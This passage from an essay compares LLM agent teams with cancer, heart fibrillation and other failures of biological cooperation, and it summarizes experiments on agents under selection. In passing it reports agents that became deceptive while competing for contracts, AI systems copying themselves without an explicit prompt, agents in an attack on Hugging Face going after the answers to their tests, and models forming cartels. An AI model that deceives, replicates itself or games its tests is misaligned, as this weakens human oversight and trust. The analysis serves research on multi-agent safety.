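Researchers can also build selection into an experiment on purpose. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 copies of one model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents paired up, and one agent in each pair chose how much to give the other, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so no agent could return a favour directly. But a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that.

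After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations. The setting satisfies every premise of the cheating account, because the prompt told the agents to maximise their own units, the richest survived, and newcomers learned from them.

The outcome depended on the model. In the best of five runs for each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 1.23% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Claude built up cooperation in three of its five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average in those runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may slide into defection if its early generosity is below some threshold.

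Generosity can survive selection for wealth if donors give less to the stingy, because generous agents then receive more. In Claude's best run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's. But the transmission term may account for much of the rise in Claude's generosity. Claude's newcomers were frequently more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Vallinder and Hughes concede that they can't rule out a transmission bias, in which the model shifts the advice towards its own tendencies whichever agents win.

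Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* by adding a control without selection. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. For 25 rounds, the agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers carried no penalty but each token the agent wrote cost one unit, so any answer longer than 100 tokens lost money.

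When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. The control had no money, and the software replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
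| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The changes in the control were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting alone may make prompts more thorough. If so, selection in the token market favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" and lowered accuracy, even though rewriting tended to raise it. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the final round descended from one founding prompt.

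Agents in the token market were paid for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. They could not have been shirking for gain, because nobody had told them about the payments or the bankruptcies, and they had no memory and got no feedback. Accuracy fell because a model that writes less also calculates less reliably. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that behaviour can resemble selfishness when no agent is pursuing its own interest. This makes the comparison with cells easier to satisfy but less informative about motives. The agents in this market also never dealt with one another, and the losses fell only on imaginary customers.

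A population can change in the same way without selection among its members. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed for contracts and revised their own methods became more deceptive, though they were not prompted to. Each agent changed itself, so the whole effect would fall in the transmission term of the Price equation. An observer who noticed only that deceptive agents had become more common might wrongly infer that they had crowded out the honest ones.

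### Whether cheats always spread

Even if all three premises hold, cheats may not take over, because selection also acts between groups. Gardner shows that the covariance in the Price equation splits into within-group and between-group parts, which can have opposite signs. The table gives a made-up case in which withholders have more copies than sharers in both teams.

| | Sharers | Withholders | Copies of each sharer | Copies of each withholder |
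|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A** | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **Team B** | 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

At the start, half of the 20 agents withhold. Afterwards there are 86 sharers and 56 withholders, so the proportion of withholders has fallen to 39%. Withholders do better than the sharers on their team, but most of them are in the team that does badly.

Willis and colleagues found something similar among their simulated users. In the shared-stock game, when groups had four members, 56% of users still had collective assistants at the end, and the groups scored 91% of the best possible total. With 64 members, those figures were 19% and 15%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models' cooperative bias persisted under simulated selection in a population of 12. The paper notes that this appears to conflict with a study of hundreds of agents that found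 worse results, and leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains the difference.

In theory, cheats can even help cooperators survive. Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, model groups that grow, split when they are full and sometimes die. Cheats multiply faster than cooperators, but groups with more cooperators are less likely to be the next to die. In harsh conditions, cooperators alone grow too slowly and the whole population dies out. Adding fast-growing cheats produces more groups, which spreads the risk of death, and the deaths fall mainly on the cheats. The benefit disappears when each group's survival is independent of the other groups. Agent teams don't grow and split, so we can learn little about them directly from the model, but it shows that the spread of cheats is not a law.

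The result also depends on who does the selecting. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that selection by far-sighted people is closer to domestication, since people can choose for traits such as obedience. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control the copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the open environment.

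In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding AI systems can go wrong because people can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, which could let selection escape human control. Pilgrim's token market supports their point about breeding, since people wrote its rules and still got a trait that nobody had asked for. For ordinary agent teams, Boudry and Friederich have the better argument, because a person or a lead agent decides how many agents to start and what to tell them.

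### What an agent would fall back on

Levin's version of the comparison doesn't require selection, but it does require a disconnected agent to have a smaller goal to fall back on. Habits from training are the best candidate for that goal.

Researchers have found different habits in different models. Models trained on social dilemmas became greedy, copies of o3 haggled, some Claude models formed cartels, and OpenAI's agents seem to have deferred too readily to one another. If agents dropped their shared goal, one model would therefore look after itself while another looked for a group to join. Haggling and deference are also ways of responding to others, so an agent could not do either alone, whereas a cell's ancestors could pursue their goals alone.

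The attack on Hugging Face also reversed Levin's order of events, because the agents started out separate, connected with one another and then behaved worse. Anderson reports that the group stayed focused on getting the answers to its tests, so its goal did not shrink either. Levin's account could still fit if the agents had lost their connection to OpenAI's wider aims, but it is circular if "connection" means only sharing those aims.

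Narrow goals can still explain why a team fails, but nothing in these cases suggests that an older goal takes over.

### Bodies that fail without a cheat

Cancer is only one way a body stops working as a whole. In ventricular fibrillation, the muscle cells of the heart's main chambers keep contracting, but no longer together. Normally, a wave of electrical activity sweeps through the muscle, each cell setting off its neighbours. A cell that has just fired can't fire again for a fraction of a second, so the wave dies out after crossing the heart. If some patches recover later than others, the wave can bend around them, re-enter muscle that is ready to fire again and break into many small circling waves. The chambers then quiver and pump almost no blood, and without treatment the person dies within minutes.

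When a heart fibrillates, none of its cells is cheating. Each one responds to its neighbours as it always has, and none leaves more descendants as a result. They are all harmed, because the heart's own blood supply stops too. The cells also haven't changed in a way that their descendants could inherit. An electric shock or a badly timed blow to the chest can make a healthy heart fibrillate, and a defibrillator can restore the rhythm in the same cells by making most of them fire at once. Heart cells are as closely related as cells can be, so their interests coincide. Hamilton's rule explains why they don't exploit one another, but shared interests don't keep them beating in time.

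Cells can also fail by acting too much alike. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of nerve cells fire in sync, and the brain can't do the work that depends on their firing differently. Anthropic's agents that flooded a queue with the same rapid requests failed in a comparable way.

Aktipis and colleagues list malformations, which result from abnormal development, separately from cancer. A cleft palate, for example, is a malformation. The roof of the mouth forms when two shelves of tissue grow towards each other and fuse, and if they don't meet in time, the child is born with a gap. This can happen even when both shelves are made of normal tissue. Mediratta's coding agents produced much the same result when each agent's work passed its own tests but the two halves failed to merge.

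Autoimmune disease is harder to classify. In type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the cells that make insulin. These immune cells multiply, as cancer cells do, but they multiply because they have recognised a target. They are applying the body's normal rule for fighting an infection to the wrong target. An observer who knew only that some cells were multiplying and harming the body could not tell this from cheating.

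An agent team could therefore reasonably be compared to either a fibrillating heart or a tumour, and the choice has to rest on evidence about the team. Cursor's agents waiting on a lock look more like the heart, and so do Carlini's, which recovered without any change to the model or the incentives.

### Which premise fails for which team

The table sets the three premises against the kinds of team that researchers have studied or proposed.

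| Kind of team | Interests that diverge | More copies for those that serve them | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One owner, fresh agents each run** | Only through clashing instructions or habits from training | No | No |
| **One owner, lasting shared memory** | The same | Possibly, if agents imitate whoever does well | Partly, through what agents write down |
| **Agents trained on individual credit** | Yes, the reward creates them | Yes, for behaviours during training | Yes, but every copy inherits them |
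| **Assistants with separate owners** | Yes, through their instructions | Yes, if users copy successful assistants | Yes, through the model and the instructions |

The premise about copies is false for teams with one owner and no lasting memory, which include Cursor's first agents and most of the Berkeley teams. Their members could still defect, but a defector would not spread at the expense of cooperators, so the part of cancer biology that explains how cheats take over does not apply to them.

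A lasting memory weakens that objection but doesn't remove it. Someone would still have to show that selfish habits spread through the notes more readily than useful ones, and in the attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented case of such spreading, the agents helped one another. When agents are trained on individual credit, all three premises can hold, but they hold within the training process. The resulting team is uniform, so the comparison with a tumour fails because no agents correspond to the healthy cells.

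Assistants with separate owners fit the comparison best, since all three of its premises can hold for them. But they are also the least like cells in a body, because they never formed a whole that one of them could defect from. Biologists would rather compare them with separate organisms that share a food supply.
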